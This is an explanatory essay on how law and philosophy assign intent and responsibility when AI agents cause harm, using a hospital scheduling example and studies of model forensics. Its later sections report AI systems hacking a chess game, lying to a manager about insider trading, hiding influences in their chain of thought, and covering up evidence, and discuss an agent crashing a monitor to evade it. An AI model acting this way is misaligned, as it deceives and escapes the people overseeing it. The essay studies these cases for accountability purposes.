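# Judging AI Harms Without Knowing What the System Intended: Foreseeability and Inferred Intent

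## Two ways to judge a harmful AI action

When an AI system causes harm, people can assign responsibility in two ways. They can compare what the system's makers and users did with what a careful person would have foreseen and done, or they can try to establish what the system itself was trying to do, as a jury does with a defendant. A person's intent is hard to establish, and an AI system's is harder, because researchers often cannot tell what it was trying to do from its behaviour, its words or its internal workings.

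Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, imagines a hospital that relies on an AI agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critically ill cardiac patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. Abungu goes on to argue that courts should make it easier for injured people to show that such a harm was foreseeable. The case is also a good place to pull apart three questions that people tend to run together:

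- What was the agent aiming at when it moved the patient?
- What did the developer, the company that built and trained the agent, know or want?
- What would a reasonable designer, meaning a hypothetical careful developer, have foreseen?

The two ways of judging can give different answers. Suppose, to fill in details that Abungu leaves open, that the agent had learned to keep the operating rooms full and that long cardiac operations got in the way. The developer wanted the sickest patients to go first and believed they would, but a careful designer would have foreseen the conflict. In that case, nobody wanted to harm the patient, but somebody was careless. Suppose instead that a bizarre fault in one record led the agent to treat the patient as if he had already had his operation. Perhaps no designer, however careful, would have foreseen that. The agent's action and the death are the same in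 both versions.

The same questions arise in real events, such as the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Objective and subjective standards

An objective standard measures conduct against what a reasonable person would have known and done, regardless of what the actor thought. A subjective standard depends on what the actor actually knew, wanted or believed.

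The U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) shows that the choice between these tests can decide whether a conviction stands. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, including one that told her to die. Colorado's courts used an objective standard, so the jury could convict him if a reasonable person would have read the messages as threats, without any finding about what he understood. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment that had upheld his conviction. It held that in a prosecution for threats, the state must show at least that the speaker was aware that others could take his words as threatening and sent them anyway. The majority acknowledged that under this rule some people who make real threats will escape conviction because the state cannot prove what they were thinking. A model's aims are likely to be even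 harder to prove, and a rule that required such proof would leave more victims without a remedy.

The reasonable person in an objective test is more careful than the average person. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, points out that a reasonable person would not text while driving, though the average person occasionally may. So a developer cannot justify skipping a test merely by showing that its competitors skip it too. But the objective test can excuse ignorance of things that no careful person would have known, because it depends on foreseeability. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated a harm of that kind.

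According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020), Germanic legal systems separate wrongfulness, which is objective and concerns whether the conduct was incorrect, from fault, which is subjective and concerns whether to blame someone for it. French law uses the word "fault" for both, and US law does not distinguish them.

Two of the three hospital questions are subjective, and they concern different actors. A court can find out what the developer knew by reading emails and test reports and having engineers testify, but it has no comparable routine for finding out what the agent was aiming at.

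### The four grades of mens rea

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that a law requires for guilt. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template that many US states have drawn on, sorts it into four grades. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, for example, uses the same four in state law. In each variation below, the agent moves the patient down the list and the patient dies. The variations differ only in the state of mind of someone at the developer.

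- Purpose: the person's conscious object is to bring about the result. An engineer wants this patient dead and edits the agent's instructions so that it will put him last.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain to follow from what she does. A manager wishes the patient no harm. She is about to install an update that will take him off this week's list, and she knows that he cannot survive the week without surgery. She installs it anyway, because a delay would upset a product launch.
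- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The manager has read a test report in which the agent misjudged the urgency of some cardiac cases. She does not know that anyone will die. She switches the agent on with no doctor to check its lists.
- Negligence: the person should be aware of such a risk and is not. Nobody at the developer ever tested whether the agent ranks urgent patients correctly, and the manager never gave it a thought. A careful developer would have run the test.

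Under the Code, proof of a higher grade also satisfies any lower one. If the definition of an offence doesn't specify a state of mind, a prosecutor has to show at least recklessness. The manager who never thought about urgency would therefore be innocent of such an offence, although the patient's family could still sue her company.

The U.S. Supreme Court treats negligence as an objective standard and the three grades above it as subjective ones, but recklessness under the Code also includes an objective test. Ignoring the risk must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. The Code's version of negligence requires a gross deviation too, while civil negligence, on which the family would probably sue, requires only a failure to take reasonable care.

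The definitions become awkward when the agent takes the manager's place, because phrases such as "conscious object" and "consciously disregards" describe people. Whether anything in a language model corresponds to these phrases depends partly on how the model is made.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random, determine those probabilities. During training, software runs the model on a passage of existing text, measures the error in its prediction of the next fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. In later stages, the software scores whole answers or tasks using human ratings, ratings by other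 models or automatic checks, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A program runs the finished model by feeding it a text, picking the next fragment according to the model's probabilities, adding that fragment to the text and feeding the longer text back in. An agent is a model inside a program that turns some of the model's output into actions. According to Abungu, agents usually have memory, tools such as web browsing or code execution, and a planning loop in which the system evaluates its results and adjusts. The article covers agents that decide how and when to act on an objective a person gives them, and even more independent agents that write and run their own code.

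In the hospital, the model might write a request for the waiting list. The surrounding program looks up the list in the hospital's database and pastes it into the model's text. The model then writes a new order of patients, in which the cardiac patient loses his place, and the program saves it as the schedule.

Many models also write out reasoning before or while they act, which researchers call the chain of thought. The hospital agent might write that the cardiac operation will probably overrun, and that two shorter ones would fit into the same room. An investigator would find such a passage useful, but the model produces its reasoning one fragment at a time, like all its other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that led the agent to move the patient.

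Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to find out what it represents and how it reaches its outputs. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers, and researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. For instance, they might check whether some pattern in the numbers tracks how ill a patient is, and whether altering that pattern changes the ranking. Abungu reports that researchers have reverse-engineered small networks and simple tasks, with some progress on larger ones. One persistent obstacle is that a single neuron in a large model can encode several unrelated concepts, so a neuron that researchers interpret as representing "urgent" might also represent something else.

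This effort is needed because nobody can simply look up the agent's aims. Conventional scheduling software has a line of code that puts cardiac emergencies first, but training doesn't produce such a line. It keeps whatever weights earned good scores, and quite different internal rules can earn the same scores. If the urgent patients in the training cases also happened to need short operations, an agent that favoured urgency and an agent that favoured short operations would have done equally well. The difference would show only when a patient urgently needed a long operation. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a study of intent in law, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, who has written that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

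Developers write down what they want from their models. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, both of which include instructions to avoid illegal activity. It adds that it is unclear how well the deployed systems follow the law. Such documents are good evidence of the developer's intentions but weak evidence of the model's, much as a school's code of conduct is weak evidence of what a particular pupil intended.

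### Who answers for the harm

The family cannot sue the agent because AI systems are not currently legal persons. A legal person is an entity that can hold rights and duties and appear in court as a party. Companies qualify, and the American Law Institute counts corporations, where relevant, among the "persons" who can commit an offence.

Some US states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. Idaho's 2022 statute, the first of its kind according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from recognising AI systems or the weather as legal persons. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws against AI personhood,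 consciousness or moral status. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that also includes bills with related provisions, counts twelve. It lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as the four states where the bills have passed.

Legal claims are therefore made against people and companies. In the hospital case these would be the developer, the hospital as deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use), and possibly individual employees. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, call human beings "the real parties in interest" in any dispute over AI. Rane describes a Canadian tribunal that took a similar view, holding an airline liable for information its chatbot had made up. In California, since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the system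 caused the harm autonomously, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Gervais and Nay note that in several US states an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Even there, the legal person is the company, not the software that runs it.

The agent's own aims may still matter, because courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds either. Gervais and Nay accordingly separate the question of who counts as a legal person from the question of whose conduct a court may treat as intentional. In tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongful injury, acts treated as intentional bring broader liability, fewer defences and punitive damages. In copyright, Ayres and Balkin note, wilful infringement exposes a defendant to statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work. The family's case against a human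 clerk would be very different if the clerk had moved the patient down the list on purpose rather than by mistake, and their lawyers will want to know whether the same is true of an agent. Ayres and Balkin think that current systems have no intentions in the human sense, and propose that courts either ascribe intent by rule or apply an objective standard.

The agent's aim is also evidence about which people may be at fault. Suppose investigators could establish that the agent moved the patient because it favoured short operations. A lasting preference like that should show up in testing, so the family's lawyers would ask for the developer's test results. A manager who had seen the pattern and launched anyway would be accused of recklessness, when she might otherwise have been accused of negligence. If the agent had instead misread a garbled record once, the fault might lie with whoever maintains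 the hospital's records.

Meanwhile, the hospital has to schedule tomorrow's operations. If the agent misread one record, better checks on the incoming data may be enough. If it prefers short operations, it is likely to do the same to the next cardiac patient, and to cardiac patients at every other hospital that uses it.

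## What it means for an AI system to intend a harm

Before an investigator can decide what the hospital's agent intended, she needs to know what would count as intent in a system without a human mind. Computer scientists have no agreed answer. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the formal definition of intention as an open problem and notes that a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems calls the attempt to define it "the road to hell".

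Three accounts of intention are clear enough to test on a language model. An intention may be a plan the agent is committed to, a pattern that makes its behaviour predictable, or a cause of its choice.

### Plans, patterns and causes

The philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as commitments to plans. A surgeon may want to spend Friday both operating and fishing, but she cannot intend to do both. Once she intends to operate, she has to work out how to get a theatre, she turns down the fishing trip, and she makes other arrangements if the theatre floods. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists these roles of an intention: it gives the agent a problem to solve, rules out conflicting intentions, and leads the agent to track whether the intention succeeds. The primer also says that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect, a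 limit that matters a great deal for harm.

In a language-model agent, such a commitment could be quite easy to find. According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), some systems keep their intentions in plain text, while others hold them in the model's internal representations. Suppose the hospital agent writes "keep theatre 3 full" in its notes, rejects every later schedule that leaves theatre 3 empty, and tries again when a schedule falls through. On Bratman's account, that looks like an intention. A note that the agent writes and then ignores does not. A one-off reply to a question does not either, because there is no later decision for it to constrain. Doing many things is also not enough. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a system does not become more of an agent simply by being able to perform more actions.

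Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves well by assuming that it wants to win and will find a good move. Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, calls this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. He holds that a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. On this view, the hospital agent would intend to keep the theatres full, even if it had written nothing down, as long as assuming that it wanted them full reliably predicted its schedules, including schedules for weeks unlike any it had seen.

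Critics think this standard is too generous. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes the objection that talk of an AI system's goals may be only a useful heuristic for describing a mechanism. It also raises a more practical worry, that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts, in which case its outputs may not reflect any stable belief. Dennett could accept the practical worry, since a system that behaves inconsistently is hard to predict. The objection about mechanism goes deeper. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which draws on the philosopher John Searle, distinguishes mental states that are about something in their own right from those that are about something only because an observer interprets them that way. We can't learn which kind a model has by successfully predicting its behavior. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language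 Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that language models have the forms of agency that people attribute to them.

The hospital can plan tomorrow's operations without settling that dispute, because it only needs a good prediction. Blame is different because we usually blame people for their motives, and two agents that behave alike may have different motives.

On the causal account, an agent intends an outcome if the prospect of that outcome helped to bring about its choice. In a language model, this would mean that something inside the model represents fuller theatres, and that the model would have produced a different schedule without that representation. A written plan that had no influence on the schedule would not count as intent. Rane remarks that it is difficult to define "intent" in terms of a model's weights. Researchers have tried to avoid this difficulty by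 defining intent in terms of choices.

### The guaranteed-outcome test

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition and give the example of Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow.

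To apply the test, an investigator needs to know which actions the agent could have taken, how likely the agent thought each outcome was, and how much it valued each outcome. The test assumes the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an agent has to pass a test, and passing is worth 10 to it. If it works honestly, it passes 40% of the time, so honest work is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. If it instead breaks into an outside system and takes the answers, it passes 95% of the time, but the effort of breaking in subtracts 1, so this option is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. The break-in also knocks the outside system offline. The agent breaks in and takes the answers, expecting the outage but indifferent to it.

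To find out which of these outcomes it intended, we hold them fixed one at a time. Each outcome gets the value it would have had after the break-in, whatever the agent now does. The agent intended the outcome if staying out of the system then becomes at least as good as breaking in:

value of breaking in ≤ value of staying out, with the outcome held fixed

| Outcome held fixed | Staying out | Breaking in | What the agent does |
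|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8.5 | Breaks in |
| The pass | 9.5 | 8.5 | Stays out |
| Possession of the answers | 9.5 | 8.5 | Stays out |
| The outage | 4 | 8.5 | Breaks in |

If the agent is going to pass 95% of the time anyway, staying out is worth 9.5, and it has no reason to break in. It also has no reason to break in if somebody has already left the answers in its folder. But if the outside system is going to fail regardless, the agent still needs the answers and still breaks in. So it intended to pass and to get the answers, while the outage was a side effect.

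The outage is still a side effect if the agent mildly dislikes outages. Suppose an outage lowers its payoff by 2. Breaking in is then worth 6.5, still more than the 4 from staying out. If the outage were going to happen either way, staying out would be worth only 2, so the agent would still break in.

The result would change if the agent had needed the outage. Suppose a monitor on the outside system blocks copying, and the agent crashes the system to get rid of the monitor. If the system were going down anyway, the agent could copy the answers without causing a crash. In the monitor case, the outage would be a means to passing, so the agent would have intended it.

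The simple version of the test fails when an agent has several reasons to act, each sufficient on its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so under the simple test he intended neither death. Their full definition therefore lets the investigator hold a set of outcomes fixed together, provided that it is the smallest set that removes the agent's reason to act. If both deaths were certain anyway, Louis would gain nothing from planting the bomb, so he intended both.

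The investigator also has to choose which alternatives to compare. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can save two people and ruin his new shoes, save one other person and keep his shoes clean, or do nothing. He saves the one. Compared with doing nothing, he intended only to save that person, but compared with saving the two, he also intended to spare his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the alternatives include what society regards as the moral choice, which seems right for judging harm. An agent that picks a dangerous shortcut over a slow, safe method looks rather innocent if we compare the shortcut only with doing nothing.

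Whether a harm counts as intended also depends on how the analyst describes the events. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a loop where hitting one man will stop it. If the analyst treats hitting the man and killing him as two events, the bystander intended only to hit him, because the collision would stop the trolley whether or not he died. If the analyst treats them as one event, the bystander intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on how the events are modeled, and think a single event is appropriate if the bystander cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. If an agent crashed a system to get past its monitor, its developer would have an obvious interest in treating the monitor stopping and the system going down as separate events, so that the agent would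 count as intending only the first.

Ward and colleagues raise a different objection, to how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner identify the result an agent intended. The inequality identifies only what the agent was trying to affect, such as whether a patient lives, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take the intended result to be the best one the agent thought possible. Ward and colleagues test this rule on a video service that recommends programmes to maximise viewing time. The service gets its highest score when, occasionally, a user falls asleep with the app running. It can't make anyone fall asleep, yet the rule implies that it intends only the viewing that happens while the user sleeps, and not the ordinary viewing for which it chose its addictive programmes. Ward and colleagues' own definition holds an outcome fixed only in the circumstances where doing so matters to the choice. Under this definition,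 an agent never intentionally causes something that would have happened whatever it did.

All of this requires knowledge of the agent's beliefs and values, which investigators rarely have. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural test, in which investigators guarantee the outcome in the real environment and see whether the system acts differently. They apply it to a software agent that other researchers had trained on a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level. By this test, the agent had never intended to collect the coin, although its designers meant it to.

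Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural version agrees with the original one if the system would choose the best action under every such change, and would switch only when it gained by switching. They think GPT-4, the OpenAI model they tested, comes close enough for the method to be useful, but acknowledge that it is unclear how well language models fit the assumption. A model that changes its answer because of a trivial difference in wording may seem to have an intention that it lacks.

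### Aims, means, side effects and accidents

In the example of the stolen answers, the agent's aim is to pass, which it values for its own sake. Having the answers is a means to that aim, and the outage is a foreseen side effect. Suppose the outage also wipes a clinic's records, and nothing the agent believed connected the system to a clinic. That loss is an accident as far as the agent's intent goes, though a careful designer might well have foreseen it.

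The guaranteed-outcome test separates aims and means from side effects and accidents. Criminal lawyers also distinguish the outage from the lost records, because the agent knew about only one of them. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) tries to capture the legal distinctions, mainly from English and American criminal law, in a form that could apply to software.

Ashton begins with what an agent must have before questions of intent make sense, including a choice of actions, its own causal model for predicting their results, plans and some preference about how things turn out. A learning program that is still trying out actions at random would not qualify. An agent that does qualify directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

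- It could have acted otherwise.
- It was capable of observing or inferring the result.
- By its own estimate, its action could cause the result.
- It aimed at the result.

An intended result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but hits, still intended to hit. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner observe that in ordinary speech we would often say he "hopes" to hit when the odds are that poor. Ashton also counts the necessary means to an intended result as directly intended, and cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption and the court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official.

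The condition about aims is too broad. Ashton allows an agent to satisfy it explicitly, by aiming at or desiring the result, or implicitly, if it had another option that it thought less likely to cause the result. Taken literally, the implicit version means that the agent directly intended the outage, because it knew that honest work was less likely to bring the system down. It also means that a woman who drives to work, knowing that she would be less likely to hit a pedestrian if she took the train, directly intends to hit one. Ashton defends the clause as a reflection of what courts do when they cannot observe what a defendant was thinking, and gives the example of someone who aims a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. This defense supports treating the choice of a dangerous option as evidence of an aim, but not as the aim itself.

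Ashton's separate category for foreseen side effects, called oblique intent, is more useful. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance and knows that the passengers will die. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test and a related earlier one to this case. Under both tests, the bomber did not intend the deaths, because he would have planted the bomb even if the passengers had been certain to die that day anyway.

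Under Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if it was almost certain, by the agent's own estimate, that the side effect would follow from the action, or that it would follow if the agent got what it wanted. In symbols, with C as a threshold for near-certainty, one of these must hold:

P(side effect, given the action) > C

P(side effect, given the intended result) > C

The second inequality covers unreliable bombs. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the passengers will probably survive. But the bomber gets his money only if it goes off, and if it does, they are almost certain to die. He therefore cannot use the bomb's unreliability to deny that he intended their deaths.

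The outage satisfies the first inequality because the agent expects it whenever it breaks in. Under the Model Penal Code, this is knowledge rather than purpose. Neither inequality includes the agent's values, so an investigator trying to establish oblique intent needs to know what the agent predicted and that it was pursuing some other result, but not how much it cared.

What an AI system predicted may still be hard to discover. Ashton assumed in 2021 that anyone with access to an algorithm could observe its judgements of what is foreseeable, though he noted that some learning algorithms make no explicit predictions. A language model has no readable entry for the probability of an outage. It may write "this will probably take the server down" in its chain of thought, but if it doesn't, it may still have foreseen the outage.

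### Misreadings, characters and crowds

Suppose a doctor tells a hospital's AI agent to "hold" a cardiac patient's surgery slot, meaning that the agent should reserve it. The agent misunderstands and postpones the operation, and the patient dies.

The accounts largely agree that the hospital agent intended to postpone the operation and that the patient's death was an accident. The agent's plan included the postponement but nothing about a death. The best way to predict the agent is to assume that it does what the staff ask, as it understands them. And if the agent did not believe that a delay could kill the patient, the prospect of his death played no part in its choice. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example to make the same point about beliefs. A man on his way to murder his uncle is so agitated that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to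 be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running him over.

But a misreading doesn't excuse everything. If the agent knew the patient could not survive the delay but thought the doctor had ordered it anyway, the death was a foreseen side effect.

It can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it has misread something. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When they repeated the request and added that the user already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. If we applied the behavioural test mechanically, we would conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues offer two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the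 user mentioned C-4, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful, in which case it may have intended to teach the user after all. We cannot tell from the two responses alone which explanation is correct.

When a model plays a character, we have to ask whose intention we are looking for. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that its goal was to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept going when the user mentioned an apple instead. GPT-4 had this goal only because someone had just typed it in, but that is no reason to discount it, since a hired burglar also gets his goal from someone else.

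Imitation is a harder case than instruction. Suppose a user asks a model to play a villainous computer in a story, and the model also controls the locks of a real building. During the story, it sends a command that locks everyone in. It may have done so to lock the doors, or because a villain would do so at that point in the story. To tell which, we can use the guaranteed-outcome test and consider whether the model would still send the command if it knew the doors were already locked. If not, it intended to lock them. If it would send the command anyway because it fit the scene, its aim was to continue the scene. Trapping people was then a side effect if the model had registered that the locks were real, and an accident if it hadn't.

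On Bratman's account, the model may have a plan for as long as the role lasts and the role rules out other courses of action. On Dennett's account, the villain's goals predict the model's behaviour well during the story but may be useless for predicting it in the next conversation. Both accounts suggest attributing the intention to the model in that role rather than to the model in general. This distinction matters to the building's owner, who has to decide whether to stop the storytelling or replace the model.

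Many agents may cause a harm together without any of them having the whole plan. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot sets up several ScraperBots, which collect large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang propose using an AI system's observable goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, an approach close in spirit to Dennett's.

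We can divide up the theft of the answers in the same way. One agent finds a way into the outside system, another copies a file it has been told to fetch, and a third submits the answers. The copying agent doesn't know that there is a test, so it would still copy the file even if a pass were certain. It intended only to copy the file. The other agents may likewise have intended only their own small tasks.

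An investigator could instead treat the whole group as one agent and ask whether the break-in would still have happened if the pass had been certain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take a similar approach to blame. A fisherman who has good reason to believe that everyone else will overfish is barely to blame for the collapse of the stock, because his own restraint would have changed almost nothing. But the fishermen as a group could have prevented the collapse and are almost fully to blame for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide that blame among the members.

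How the group came to act together matters when judging intention. If a coordinating agent knew about the test and assigned the tasks, that agent had the plan, and the others were closer to tools. If the agents merely reacted to one another's messages, there may be no plan for an investigator to find. Even then, the group as a whole might pass the behavioural test, and assuming that it wants to pass might still be the easiest way to predict its behaviour.

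## Inferring intent from actions, stated reasoning and altered reruns

After an agent causes harm, investigators usually have a log of what it did, and often the reasoning it wrote as it acted. If they can still run the model, they can also repeat the episode with one feature changed, or ask the model why it did what it did. Researchers have tried all these methods on language models, with mixed results.

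*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post by researchers who carry out such investigations, calls this work model forensics. The post distinguishes misalignment, in which a system knowingly violates the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it causes harm without realising. The right remedy depends on which it was. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make a program run faster, its developer can block destructive commands until a person approves them, but a model trying to escape the monitoring will look for a way around the block. The distinction depends on what the model knew, so it is closer to the law's category of knowledge than to purpose.

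### Reading the action record

An action record lists the commands an agent ran, the files it opened and the messages it sent. In the hospital case, the record might show that the agent opened the cardiac patient's notes, moved him to the bottom of the list, and moved him down again after a nurse restored his place. The second move would rule out a single slip, but we still wouldn't know whether the agent was trying to keep the theatres full or following what it took to be a doctor's order.

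Actions that look damning can have benign explanations. In one case from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, testers slipped fake defamatory material about Anthropic into Claude Opus 4.5's web search results, and the model made up different results. The model seemed to be lying to protect its maker. Anthropic investigated and found that the model had mistaken the material for a prompt injection (text planted to hijack an AI system), which its training had taught it to ignore. The post lists ten cases in which a closer look turned up a benign explanation for alarming behaviour. The cases were chosen to make that point, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour is benign.

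Plain incompetence is another possibility. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses an experiment in which models played against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was hacking. But the experimenters' definition of a hack also covered moves that were merely unexpected, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though weak players also make unexpected moves.

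Even a complete and accurate record would leave the agent's aims open. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for an observer who knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation. They were thinking of machines that try to learn what humans want, but the argument works equally well the other way round. They divide the agent into a reward function R, which scores each action by how much the agent wants it, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The observer knows only the behaviour, π, and has to work backwards from it:

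p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. So if an observer assumes nothing about how an agent plans, the agent's behaviour is compatible with every possible set of wants.

Suppose the hospital agent can either operate on the cardiac patient or postpone him, and always postpones him. All of these accounts fit:

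| What the agent wants | Score for operating | Score for postponing | How it plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| To postpone him | 0 | 1 | Picks the highest score |
| To avoid postponing him | 0 | −1 | Picks the lowest score |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Postpones him whatever the scores |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account of an agent's behavior doesn't rule out absurd ones, such as an agent that always picks the option it likes least. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate an account. Reversing both the wants and the planner turns the sensible account into the absurd one and adds almost nothing to the program. An account in which the agent wants nothing may even be shorter than a realistic one, which would have to describe both the agent's wants and its particular weaknesses as a planner.

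They conclude that the observer has to make assumptions about how rational the agent is, and that observation alone can't supply these. We make such assumptions about each other all the time. A jury assumes that a man who aims a gun at someone and fires is not trying to miss. This is less safe with a language model, which may do one task very well and fail at an easier one. So in practice the investigator has to distinguish an agent that wanted the bad result from one that planned badly. Altered reruns don't solve this problem, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every altered situation. Evidence from inside the model might solve it, because the proof covers only behaviour.

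Real records are also incomplete and very long. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face's analysis of the July 2026 intrusion found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Anyone can pick a few sinister-looking commands out of a log that long. Summerfield and colleagues compare this danger to attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

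Accounts of what an AI system did can also leave out the people involved. Summerfield and colleagues cite the famous report that GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

The agent may also tamper with the record. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. If an investigator can prove that an agent deleted its logs, the deletion is evidence that the agent knew it had something to hide, unless it had an innocent reason such as freeing disk space.

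### Reading the chain of thought

If the agent wrote out its reasoning, investigators have more direct evidence of its intent. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model managing a share portfolio was under pressure to do better and received an insider tip. When it later reported to its manager, it sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it couldn't admit to acting on inside information and would make up a different explanation. Such a passage is hard to reconcile with an innocent misunderstanding of the rules, though the model may have been playing the part of a crooked trader.

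A chain of thought can also suggest explanations that investigators would not have thought of. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that this is its main value for forensics. A monitor that could correctly answer any yes-or-no question about a model's behaviour would still be of limited use to investigators who didn't know what to ask.

A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes their study and repeats it on other models. Each hint points to a particular answer, for example through a remark by the user or a note in the question's metadata. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably made the difference, and the experimenter checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude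 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were, on average, longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, detailed explanation does not show that it is candid. When training rewarded models for exploiting such hints, they used them more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Investigators therefore can't apply a rate measured on one model to another. The rates also depend on the method used to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledged the hint. When Young applied three methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed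 by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A keyword search also found that about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of their final answers did. Young takes this to suggest that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. They may instead omit it because final answers are short. An investigator who sees only the final answers will miss many of these acknowledgements.

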